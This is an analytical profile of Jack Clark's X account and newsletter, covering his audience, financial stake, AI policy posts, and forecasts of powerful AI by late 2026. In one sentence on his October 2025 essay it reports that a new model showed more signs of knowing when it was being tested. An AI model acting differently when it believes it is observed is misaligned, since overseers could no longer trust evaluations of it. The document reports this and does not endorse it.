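# Jack Clark's X account, @jackclarkSF, on AI policy and forecasts

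## The account, its author and its readers

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, and has been its Head of Public Benefit since March 2026. On X, he posts as @jackclarkSF about AI research, AI policy and how fast the technology is improving. He also writes Import AI, a weekly newsletter on AI research that he started in 2016. Many of his posts announce or summarize an issue of the newsletter.

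Clark comes from Brighton, England, and graduated in 2009 with a degree in English literature and creative writing, according to *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), a profile on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He became a technology reporter, first at The Register, where he covered data centres and supercomputers, and from 2014 at Bloomberg. Alistair Barr, his editor at Bloomberg, remembers him pressing for AI stories every few days in 2015, when few people cared about the subject. In August 2016 Clark told a colleague, Joe Weisenthal, that he had left Bloomberg because AI mattered more than anything else. He joined OpenAI, became its policy director, and left to help found Anthropic in 2021. He led Anthropic's policy team until March 2026, when Sarah Heck took over and he moved to lead the new Anthropic Institute. Anthropic formed the institute from three of its research teams, one that stress-tests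 models, one that studies how people use them, and one that tracks their effect on jobs and the economy.

Clark's change of job affects how to read the account. He no longer heads the team that argues Anthropic's case to governments, but the company now employs him to tell the public about AI. TIME's *Jack Clark* (2026) describes the Institute's task as sharing "information that only Anthropic knows" so that others can prepare for the shocks that many of the company's employees expect. His posts on what AI can now do are therefore close to his job description, even when he writes them in his own voice.

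### Import AI

Clark describes the newsletter as an attempt to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to a large number of people. He writes it because he believes that if more people know what the researchers know, societies will build what they need to stay stable through the change. When he began, he had just left his job as a newspaper reporter and other people held the private knowledge, but he now works for one of the companies that hold it.

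In a typical issue, Clark summarises several research papers and explains why he thinks they matter. He also regularly includes short science fiction stories he has written. Some issues drop this format. *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) contains a long essay based on a lecture at Oxford, followed by a story in which he tries to imagine a good version of the singularity, his word for a period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them.

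The newsletter's readership has grown, though the only figures come from biographies. ITIF's *Jack Clark*, an undated page from a Washington think tank, gives more than 25,000 readers. Clark's personal website gives 70,000 a week, in a text he must have written in 2024 or later, since it lists positions that ended that year. By 2026 the number was "more than 100,000 people every week", a phrase that appears word for word in both *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and *Unfinished Revolutions*, an events page from Oxford's Schwarzman Centre. Because two unconnected institutions use the same wording, the number very probably comes from Clark, who is in a position to know it. None of these figures is an independent count, and "read" may mean only that the email arrived.

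### What he posts

Digg, the news aggregator, published a breakdown of 200 of Clark's recent posts in June 2026. A program did the sorting.

| Digg's category | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Policy transparency | 29.8% |
| AI progress and benchmarks | 23.3% |
| Import AI | 12.4% |
| National security | 8% |
| Recursive self-improvement | 7% |

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems and compare them over time. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

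The table is reliable for little beyond the rough order of the categories. A share of 29.8% of 200 posts would be 59.6 posts, so either the program split posts between categories or the base was not exactly 200. Unlike the other categories, "Import AI" is defined by the source of the material, so a post announcing an issue on Chinese chips could as easily go under national security. About a fifth of the posts fall outside all five categories. The sample may also reach back to the months when Clark still ran policy, which would help explain the table's top line. Still, it seems safe to conclude that recursive self-improvement, the subject of the one forecast that TIME mentions, takes up a small part of what a follower sees.

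The posts are more varied than the labels suggest. In September 2025 Clark posted Anthropic's own data on the use of Claude by country and by US state. In January 2026 Clark, a former reporter, pointed his followers to work at Meta on using AI to optimise kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. In February 2026 he compared the state of the evidence about AI and jobs to computer vision around 2010, two years before a neural network called AlexNet changed that field. He also posts fiction from his newsletter. The *Jack Clark* page on upcarta, a site where users recommend things to read, lists a thread from 6 August 2022 in which he offered one "spicy take" on AI policy for every like.

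### From newsletter to thread

When Clark has an argument to make on X, he uses a thread, a series of linked posts by one author. He usually publishes the long version first in Import AI, with the papers, the reasoning and the doubts, then posts a short thread with the conclusion and a few charts. He did this in May 2026 with his forecast that AI will build its own successor.

This kind of compression starts in the newsletter itself, where each research item has a headline and, under it, a one-line comment between dots. In *Import AI 482*, Clark covered AscendGYM, a benchmark from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute in China, and commented that it "will help China do its own form of RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. Someone who saw only that line might conclude that Chinese laboratories were close to AI that improves itself. The item underneath is about a much narrower development, a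 benchmark that makes it easier to use AI to write kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. This matters to Chinese developers because export controls limit their access to foreign chips. The comment is defensible, since faster kernels do make AI development cheaper, but readers need the full item to see that it concerns only one component.

Readers on X therefore tend to miss the scope of Clark's claims. *Import AI 477*, which printed his October 2026 lecture to the International Monetary Fund, is titled *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*. In the note above the text, Clark (2026) allowed that readers might "quibble over the details", placed the world in the "early stages", and explained that he had concentrated on the benefits and would cover the risks in later issues. Anyone who sees only the title misses all of this. A line from his fiction could also pass for a prediction on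 X, whereas in the newsletter the story follows an essay and is plainly a way of thinking through a scenario.

The one advantage of Clark's X threads over his Import AI essays is that readers will find more replies disputing his claims. Only paying subscribers can comment on Import AI, whereas on X a stranger, a rival or a government official can reply in public within minutes.

### Who reads the account

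Digg counted 132,800 followers for the account in June 2026, including well-known AI researchers and the heads of AI companies. That audience is large for such technical writing, and about the same size as the newsletter's. The two probably overlap a good deal, so adding them would overstate his reach.

A list of followers is weak evidence of influence, because following takes one click and X may not show a follower a given post. Evidence that people read Clark closely has to come from how they use his words, and there is some for technical readers. Simon Willison, a software developer with a widely read weblog, quoted him on 23 December 2024 on reports that AI progress had "hit a wall". On 20 January 2025 he quoted Clark's comparison of Microsoft's yearly AI spending with the total cost of the ITER fusion reactor. Journalists notice Clark too, though the evidence for this is weaker. When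 a social media post in 2026 retold the story of his exit from Bloomberg, Weisenthal dug out their ten-year-old messages and remarked, according to 凤凰网, that he should have paid more attention. Weisenthal is an old colleague, so his interest is little evidence of interest among the press in general.

Clark most wants policymakers to read his account. He told TIME that he published his forecast about self-improving AI to alert them to the evidence, so that they might consider options outside their usual range. The clearest sign that any of them read the account came in October 2025, when David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, attacked Anthropic in a reply to one of Clark's posts. The reply shows that Clark's posts can reach senior officials, but not that they have led any official to change course.

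Such an effect would be hard to isolate anyway, because Clark has many other ways of reaching officials, who may have heard his arguments from him in person. He sat on the US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee from 2021 to 2024 and co-chaired a working group on AI and computing power at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University where he was a fellow, also lists his events with the Army Cyber Institute and the GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress. The ITU now lists him as a member of its commission on AI.

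When American politicians reacted to Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, they were responding to people at the company other than Clark. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reports calls for new rules after two researchers said that AI could lead to human extinction. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that a month later Senator Bernie Moreno criticized the chief executive for an "alarmist approach" and "panic-inducing" comments. Clark had been posting about the same dangers for years. This suggests that his account is well placed to inform people who already follow AI, but less able to influence other people.

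### What Clark has at stake

Nearly all of Clark's wealth is in Anthropic. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) cited a Forbes estimate of $3.7 billion. By September, the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans put him at $15.5 billion. Anthropic went public on 19 November, and *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) put each of the seven founders above $20 billion. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting firm, gives the most exact figures. It reports that Clark sold 3.4 million shares in the offering for about $280 million before tax and kept 238.9 million, worth $23.2 billion at the first day's close of $97.17. He cannot sell the shares he kept for 365 days.

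Each $1 rise in the share price therefore adds about $239 million to his wealth on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave Clark with shares worth some $4.6 billion at that price. The pledge, which is a promise about future giving, weakens his personal motive, but he still has an interest in a higher share price because it would also give him more to donate.

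It is unclear which way Clark's stake in Anthropic pushes his posts. Posts about rapid progress clearly suit a shareholder. Gerry Tsoukalas, an Oxford professor, told Cameron that Anthropic must now grow into a valuation "that assumes it wins at absolutely everything", and investors will pay such a price only if they expect AI to keep improving fast. Warnings may hurt the company by frightening customers and inviting regulation, or help it by advertising the power of its product. Clark has also said things that a promoter would have left out. According to the notes to Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), he told the economist Tyler Cowen in March 2025 that he expected AI to bring economic growth of 3–5%, when some enthusiasts were forecasting 20–30%.

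His professional position may affect his judgement more than the money does. In September 2026 he told NPR that slowing AI down is a "collective action problem" (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*). In such a problem, everyone might gain if all held back, but nobody gains by holding back alone. Plenty of people with no stake in an AI company would agree with him, but this description also makes it easiest for someone at Anthropic to carry on, so Clark would have reason to find it convincing whether or not it was true.

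He does not hide any of this. In the October 2026 newsletter, Clark called himself a narrator of what is happening in AI, a principal agent behind it, and a translator between many communities, and wrote that he was trying "to be truthful and to be clear about my own culpability". That is unusually frank for an executive a month before his company's stock market debut. It does not settle the problem, though, because he chooses which facts to report and supplies many of them himself. In the lecture printed below that note, he offered as evidence the claim that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. Outsiders cannot check that number, and the amount of code is a poor measure of research anyway.

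For readers, the practical difference between posts is where their facts come from. The January 2026 post on kernels was about another company's work, and Clark had no obvious reason to flatter anyone. The September 2025 figures on Claude use are based on conversations that only Anthropic can see.

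## Posts on AI policy and their relation to Anthropic's positions

### The 2022 thread

Clark posted his most candid remarks on AI policy on 6 August 2022, in a "spicy take" thread of about 80 posts. Anthropic was then little more than a year old and had nothing on sale. Clark (2022) was most critical of people in his own line of work. He wrote that much of what policy teams at large technology companies do is "follow the birdie" with government, which means getting officials to look at one area of the technology and away from another.

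Clark blamed the way companies organise their policy teams. Many, he said, act as a second line of brand defence behind public relations, reacting to whatever might look bad. They cannot build anything themselves and have to bargain with other departments for technical help, so they mostly rebrand existing projects. Some companies deliberately keep them away from engineers, and Clark regularly got emails from engineers asking him to introduce them to their own employer's policy staff. Little in these jobs rewards people for caring how AI works, which makes it easier to understand his complaint that most policy people don't care. He named no companies, so outsiders cannot check these accounts.

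Clark argued that companies build AI because it is expensive and they can pay for it, and that universities come to depend on them. He said the same money pays for people who can go to meetings all year and slowly shift what officials regard as reasonable. Clark counted himself among them. He had gained a fair amount of influence just by turning up for years to talk about measuring and monitoring AI, and he found this both fun and frightening.

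Clark thought most policy forums were a waste of time because people read out prepared positions, thanked each other and left. In his view, proposals succeeded only when they were "wildly specific". His example was the popular idea of a CERN for AI, a public laboratory modelled on the European physics centre. He called it cute and asked which agency would own it and who would fund it over the long term.

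A year later Clark tried to meet that standard himself in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), which proposed that governments set the goals of AI regulation and require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. Clark had noted in the thread that outside auditors are hard to set up because governments have to arrange the money and most capable people would rather work at AI companies. Under the proposal, the companies pay, and competing regulators can offer better salaries than a ministry. A regulator that depends on fees from the companies it inspects may go easy on them, so the government still needs enough expertise to check the regulators.

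Clark doubted that governments had such expertise. He wrote that no secret team in a Western government was building very large general models, only teams doing applied intelligence work. Later events indirectly support him. In February 2026, after Anthropic rejected the Defense Department's contract terms, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its models, according to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. A government with an equally good model of its own would have had less reason to fight over a supplier's terms. The US government could still have had a secret project that was less advanced or unfinished.

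His praise for China's approach to synthetic media has also held up. In January 2023 China introduced rules requiring companies to label AI-generated media that might mislead people, well before most Western countries had anything similar. But in the same thread Clark wrote that China was finding new methods of political control through AI surveillance and selling them abroad.

Clark's claim that Western governments had shown "pretty much zero interest in regulating AI" beyond a few products has held up worst. It was too strong even when he made it, because the European Union had been working on its AI Act since 2021. The EU adopted the act in 2024, and California passed a law on frontier AI in 2025. His related point, that legislators were writing rules no existing technology could enforce, is harder to dismiss. He gave the example of fairness, which policymakers assumed somebody could measure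 accurately.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, published a critique of the thread. AEI's *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* sets out his general position, though it is not a reply to Clark. Thierer agrees that governments are falling further behind, which he calls the "pacing problem". But he thinks regulators who try to cover everything spread their staff and budgets too thin to keep up with the work. He has long preferred informal tools such as voluntary standards. Clark argued against relying on such tools in the thread, saying that norms and best practices work only on people who have a reason to adopt them. The two men disagree about whether governments can learn enough, at a bearable cost, to make enforceable rules worth having. Clark believed that better measurement would let them, and this became the basis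 of the policies he promoted at Anthropic.

### SB 53

The first big test was SB 53, a California law from September 2025. It requires frontier AI companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing power to disclose how they test for safety and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

Clark posted in support of California's SB 53 on 8 September 2025, the day Anthropic endorsed it, and again on 30 September, the day after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. He said Anthropic would prefer a federal standard, because one set of rules is easier to follow than fifty. He backed a state law anyway because he expected companies to build very powerful systems within a few years and did not think the country could wait for Congress. He wrote that, without a federal standard, SB 53 was "a solid blueprint for AI governance that cannot be ignored".

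Anthropic gave the same reasons in its own announcement, and Clark's posts did not go beyond them. But the bill fits what he had wanted in 2022, because it makes companies produce information that governments lack, without requiring officials to judge a model themselves.

Backing SB 53 carried some risk for Anthropic. In October 2026 Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that the company had helped to pass the bill when AI regulation was very unpopular and had argued for a stronger version. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his statement. Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticises Anthropic, accepts that the company sacrificed a good deal for the measures on Amodei's list, including SB 53.

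Clark was less supportive of a similar bill in New York, the RAISE Act. In June 2025 he posted that Anthropic had no official position on it, but that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who sponsored it, told TechCrunch that this criticism missed the mark because he had designed the bill not to apply to small companies. Four months later, Clark was on the other side of the argument over whether such regulation hurts smaller companies.

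### The dispute with David Sacks

In October 2025, Clark published the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" in Import AI. He argued that AI would keep improving and that people should be both hopeful and afraid because the laboratories are making "a real and mysterious creature" rather than a predictable machine. Part of his evidence was Anthropic's newest model, which was much better at coding and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. He summed up the essay on X with two charts.

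The essay's policy advice was modest. Clark thought people in AI should spend less time trying to convince others of their own theories of disaster and more time listening to labour groups and religious leaders, among others. He also thought that if the public worried about jobs or AI systems with the wrong goals, it should force companies to publish what they knew.

Sacks, the White House adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a company shapes rules to serve its own interests. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was damaging startups.

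Clark answered in a short series of posts. He wrote that Anthropic had many startup customers and that working with them had shaped its views on regulation. The rules it proposed used a size threshold to exempt small companies. Anthropic also wanted federal rules, which would address the patchwork of state laws that Sacks was complaining about. Clark offered to work with Sacks on the federal rules.

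These replies addressed the harm to startups fairly convincingly, but they dealt much less with Anthropic's motives, the more serious part of the charge. The dispute continued without Clark. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Sacks was accusing Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers. Amodei posted that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as slowing technology down.

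### Does the size threshold answer the charge?

Anthropic's transparency framework, released in July 2025, would require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and a summary of how they tested each new model. Anthropic suggested that the cut-off could be yearly revenue of about $100 million or yearly spending of about $1 billion on research and capital. It wanted the government to revise these figures as the industry changed.

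Anthropic's proposal would cover a company that crosses either threshold. A startup with $20 million in revenue and $50 million in research spending falls well below both. A laboratory with no revenue that spends $1.5 billion a year would be covered, and should be, because a model can be dangerous before it makes any money. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so in this respect the law is less demanding of mid-sized developers than Anthropic's proposal.

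The threshold is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted to overwhelm startups with paperwork. Most AI startups build on other companies' models and would never have to file anything. A startup that trains its own frontier models might have to file reports as it grew, but by then it could afford to write them.

SB 53's threshold is a weaker answer to the charge of regulatory capture, because it settles who must obey the rule, while capture is about who designs the rule and who gains from it. Anthropic already published most of what its framework would require, so the law would add little work for Anthropic but more for any large rival that published less. But a sincere safety advocate would also propose making everyone do what the most careful company does, so the content of SB 53 cannot show which motive was at work. A rule that would constrain Anthropic itself is a better test,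 and there were two in 2026.

### Slowing AI down

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to halt development of its models if they outpaced its safety procedures. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused and others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

Clark's statements over the following months fit that reasoning closely. In June he and Marina Favaro, a colleague at the Anthropic Institute, published a long post on AI systems that help to build their successors. According to Quartz (2026), they called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or pause frontier development together. According to the headline of Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026), the company urged "a global pause on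 development", but Clark and Favaro had asked only for the option. Clark explained the difference two weeks later on the BBC podcast The Interview, in the episode *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026). He said the industry has a gas pedal but no brake, and that he wanted to build the brake so the world could choose to pause AI research while keeping the benefits in areas such as medicine.

When he described slowing AI as a "collective action problem" in September, he was thus restating the company's February argument. In his IMF lecture in Bangkok in October, he went a little further and called for stricter regulation and, if necessary, slower development, as Huxiu's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中AI* (2026) reports.

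The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but a company that promises to slow down only when everyone else does doesn't have to change anything until the others agree. Much therefore depends on how hard the company works to bring about an agreement.

Clark explained in 2022 why that would be difficult. He wrote that the most robust ways to reduce AI risk seemed to need full sharing of information between the US and China and constant monitoring of the software on all computers, and added "Pretty hard to do!" He also noted that antitrust law discourages companies from coordinating, even on projects that are good for society. The kind of brake he now wants would have to deal with both problems. By his earlier standard, it also needs an owner and a budget. In October 2026 Anthropic was still working out whether ideas on pacing from a recent essay by Amodei could be put into policy language,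 according to Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team.

### The leaked bill and the November statement

Cimino was defending a draft federal bill that Anthropic had sent to a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026, the day before Clark spoke in Bangkok and called for stricter regulation. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

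That standard is very hard to meet for a technology that often surprises its developers. Clark wrote in the 2022 thread that nobody can reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do, and that developers have to find its unwanted abilities after training and before release, a task he called "possibly intractable". If he was right, officials could rarely show in time that a particular disaster was foreseeable, let alone imminent.

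The draft would also have overridden significant parts of state law. Clark had said he preferred a "federal standard", and in 2025 he had treated state law as the fallback while Congress did nothing. The draft might have replaced that fallback with something weaker. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Mowshowitz thought the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no law.

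Cimino said that the draft bill put existing company proposals into legal language and left out some of what Anthropic would like to see (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mowshowitz replied that people read a circulated bill as a statement of what its sponsor wants. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the company would change the draft. Amodei later conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

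The high bar also has a more sympathetic reading. In a 2024 retrospective on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Clark argued that policies built around a specific risk tend to give a regulator huge power, and that governments seldom give power back. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, likewise asks for rules that are as simple as possible and impose no more burden than necessary. After its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic had new reason to fear a government that could block its products at will. Still, the restrictions the company wanted on that power would also limit what anyone could do to Anthropic.

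On 18 November, the day before Anthropic went public, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, accusing the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed. Other signatories include Nate Soares, who runs an institute that warns of extinction from AI, and Guillaume Verdon, known online for wanting AI to develop faster. The two are unlikely to agree on what a good AI law would contain, so the range of signatories is better evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread than that any particular criticism is right.

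Clark does not appear to have posted about the draft bill or the statement. He had left the policy team by then, so it was not his job to answer for the bill. But he was a founder who had posted about AI legislation for years, and followers who relied on his account would have missed the company's most damaging policy story that year.

### How far the posts follow the company

On particular laws and company decisions, Clark's posts since 2025 have matched Anthropic's positions very closely. He endorsed SB 53 on the same day as the company and for the same reasons, and his argument about slowing down repeated the one Anthropic had used to justify dropping its pledge. No clear example from these two years shows Clark publicly opposing an Anthropic policy. He probably also influenced some of the company's positions, since he led the policy team for most of that time and had been pushing for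 measurement and monitoring long before the company had a position for him to follow.

The change since 2022 is clearest in how Clark talks about companies. That year he called most talk of democratising AI "PR-friendly bullshit" and wrote that some people in the field were privately just trying to win the race. In 2025 and 2026, when he and Anthropic had more to lose, he still said that AI frightened him and that he was partly to blame, but he no longer described how policy teams like his own tried to influence governments.

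The best evidence that Clark's warnings are sincere is that he was already making them in 2022, when he had no product to promote. That year he called the gap between AI progress and government capacity "genuine nightmare fuel", at a time when, as he put it, talking about AI alignment in public was like signing up to be pelted with rotten vegetables. His later warnings also brought Anthropic a powerful enemy in the White House.

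Clark's posts can serve Anthropic even if he believes what he writes. His warnings make the company look important and responsible, which helps it recruit staff and get a hearing in Washington, where it asks for rules it can accept. In 2026 the company gave up its promise to halt and drafted a bill that would have made its models hard to block. In both cases it chose what suited its business. The best evidence of Anthropic's self-interest is that its draft bill regulated the company too lightly, so Sacks was wrong to accuse it of seeking heavy regulation to crush startups.

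Clark is probably sincere, but his sincerity is a poor guide to whether a policy is good. He made a similar point in 2022, when he observed that nearly everyone working on AI believes they are "one of the good people" and that this is statistically unlikely.

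## Posts on scaling and the forecast of powerful AI by the end of 2026

Clark assumes in both his warnings and his policy advice that AI will keep improving fast. In late 2024, press reports cast doubt on this by saying that scaling was hitting a wall. Scaling is the practice of training ever larger models with ever more compute, the computing power used to train and run them.

### Clark's answer to the "wall"

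Clark first published his reply in his newsletter, *Import AI 395* (Clark, 2024), on 23 December, rather than on X. He based it on o3, a new OpenAI model. The Decoder credited the newsletter when it covered the argument in *AI progress in 2025 will be "even more dramatic," says Anthropic co-founder*.

Until 2024, companies improved their models mainly by using more compute to train them. Once trained, a model did about the same amount of calculation for each word of its answer, however hard the question. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to teach o3 to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Such a model can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again, so letting it run for longer often produces a better answer. Researchers call the computing power used this way test-time compute. Clark argued that gains from test-time compute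 would add to those from larger models, and predicted faster progress in 2025 than in 2024.

Clark had good evidence, since o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems where the previous best was 2%. He conceded that the reports of a wall were true "in a very narrow sense", because larger models had been gaining less on difficult benchmarks. But he left that out of the line under his headline, where he declared that everyone who had spoken of a wall was wrong.

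The new method also required a lot of compute. Clark noted that the top-scoring version of o3 used 170 times as much as the low-scoring one. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that many people misread OpenAI's charts for o1, the model before o3, in which accuracy rose in a straight line while compute rose exponentially. If each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points, for example, a gain of thirty points requires a thousand times as much compute. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, warned in 2025 that the compute used to train models for reasoning could not keep growing tenfold every few months. It expected growth to slow to about fourfold a year once this training used as much compute as the largest training runs.

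Clark was right that AI progress had not hit a wall. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In January 2026 Amodei cited its figure of about four hours for Claude Opus 4.5. By May, according to The Decoder, the best models had reached roughly twelve hours. It is harder to say whether AI progress was faster in 2025 than in 2024, because Clark never named a measure of speed.

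### Microsoft and the fusion reactor

A month later, in *Import AI 396*, Clark (2025) compared the $80 billion that Microsoft planned to spend on AI data centres in one year with the $40–70 billion that ITER, an international fusion reactor, will cost over two or three decades. Microsoft's $80 billion would buy eight James Webb space telescopes, or cover a little under a tenth of the annual US defence budget. He concluded that private companies, rather than governments, were building a technology of great strategic importance.

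Clark gave the period as 2025, but Constellation Research's *8 takeaways* specifies Microsoft's fiscal year, which had begun the previous July. The slip hardly affects his point, and spending has since grown. Lightsource (2026), a company blog, estimates that the five largest cloud companies will make capital investments of $775–800 billion in 2026, about three times the 2024 total. That is more than nine-tenths of the defence budget Clark used for comparison, although not all of it is for AI. The spending shows how confident these companies are, but they could still lose money on it.

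### How the forecast took shape

If more compute kept producing better models, very capable systems might be close. Amodei had written in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay on the benefits of "powerful AI", that such AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer.

Anthropic made the forecast sound more definite. Anthropic (2025) wrote in its 6 March 2025 submission to the White House science office that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" and that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. In the public announcement of the submission, Anthropic went further and wrote "we expect" such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. It attributed this expectation to Amodei's essay, but the essay was less definite.

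Clark used the firmer version that month, telling Politico that "powerful AI systems will be built" in late 2026 or early 2027. Willison, who normally ignores such statements from AI companies, shared this one because he respected Clark's newsletter. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, given in June to a House committee on competition with China, Clark (2025) said that the US could win the race to build powerful AI but also had to make it safe. According to IT Brew (2025), he again said it would be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027.

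In September 2025 Clark posted on X that powerful AI was on track to be "buildable end of 2026, running many copies 2027". This was more precise than his testimony because it gave separate dates for building the system and running it on a large scale. In January 2026 Amodei, his chief executive, wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away but also "considerably further out". Clark's posts on policy followed the company closely, but his forecast was firmer than Amodei's.

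### What counts as powerful AI

Amodei's essay describes a model with six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
2. It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, with more skill than the most capable humans.
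3. It can take on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and complete them on its own, asking for clarification when it needs to.
4. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work separately on unrelated tasks or together, as human colleagues would.

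He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Anthropic's submission to the White House set a lower bar for powerful AI than Amodei had. It kept the comparison to a country of geniuses, but its list of properties left out the number of copies, their speed and their ability to work together. It also required intellectual ability "matching or exceeding" that of Nobel winners, while Amodei had required the AI to be smarter than them. Clark's September post included the many copies again, but allowed an extra year for running them.

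### Greenblatt's critique

In November 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to make the forecast testable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all. In a comment on the piece on LessWrong, a reader said they knew of no recent mention of the forecast except Clark's X post.

Greenblatt reasoned that AI matching Amodei's description could do three kinds of work with virtually no human help: AI research and development, the remote part of scientific research at almost any company or laboratory, and most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He would count the forecast as wrong if AI clearly could do none of them by the start of July 2027. Anthropic had given no probability, so he assumed it meant about 50%.

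He did not want to wait until 2027, so he worked out what should happen before then if Anthropic's forecast was right. He started from a detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI reaches roughly the forecast level in September 2027. Anthropic's date was six months earlier, and he judged that real progress was already about four months behind the scenario. That left 17 months for progress that takes 27 months in the scenario, so he shortened every stage to about 60% of its length.

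| Date | What Greenblatt's timeline required |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI usually completes engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | AI usually completes tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI exists |

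Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete pointed to about 16 hours by the end of 2026, far short of what the timeline required. He also thought METR's tasks were easier than typical work inside an AI company, since they are neater and easier to check. He estimated that even if AI made engineers ten times as productive, overall AI progress might be only about 70% faster, because engineering is just one part of research. A breakthrough could make progress faster than the trend, but he thought breakthroughs that large happened about once a decade.

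He took most seriously the objection that the trend might be a poor basis for a forecast. Eighteen months earlier, AI could barely do software engineering on its own, so there was little history to extrapolate from. He therefore gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times as productive by the end of 2026.

By May 2026, progress was slower than Anthropic's forecast required but faster than Greenblatt had expected. Models could handle twelve-hour tasks on METR's tests. Greenblatt had guessed that they could handle tasks only half as long inside a company, which would be about six hours. That was a little short of the day-long tasks that his timeline for Anthropic's forecast listed for March, and far short of the two-week tasks it listed for June. But twelve hours in May was well ahead of the trend he expected, which reached 16 hours only in December.

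Clark also gave odds that month that were hard to reconcile with his September post. Alongside his 60% forecast for the end of 2028, he gave a 30% chance that AI would build its own successor unaided by the end of 2027, The Decoder reported. If Greenblatt was right that powerful AI could do this, Clark must by then have thought powerful AI was unlikely to arrive in 2026. Alternatively, Clark may have a less demanding definition of powerful AI than Greenblatt does.

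### The forecast in December 2026

| Amodei's requirement | Evidence by 5 December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than Nobel winners in most fields | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis; invariant subspace counterexample | Met in mathematics, not shown in most fields |
| Uses a remote worker's tools better than the best humans | 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index; 36% on Realtime-Bench | Not met |
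| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | A proof after more than two days' work; many failures on freelance projects | Partly met |
| Controls robots and laboratory equipment | No demonstration across a wide range of equipment | Not shown |
| Millions of copies at 10–100 times human speed | Models still too slow for many real-time tasks | Not met, but copies not due until 2027 |
| Copies work separately or together | Separate copies already serve different users; no demonstration of teamwork on this scale | Partly met |

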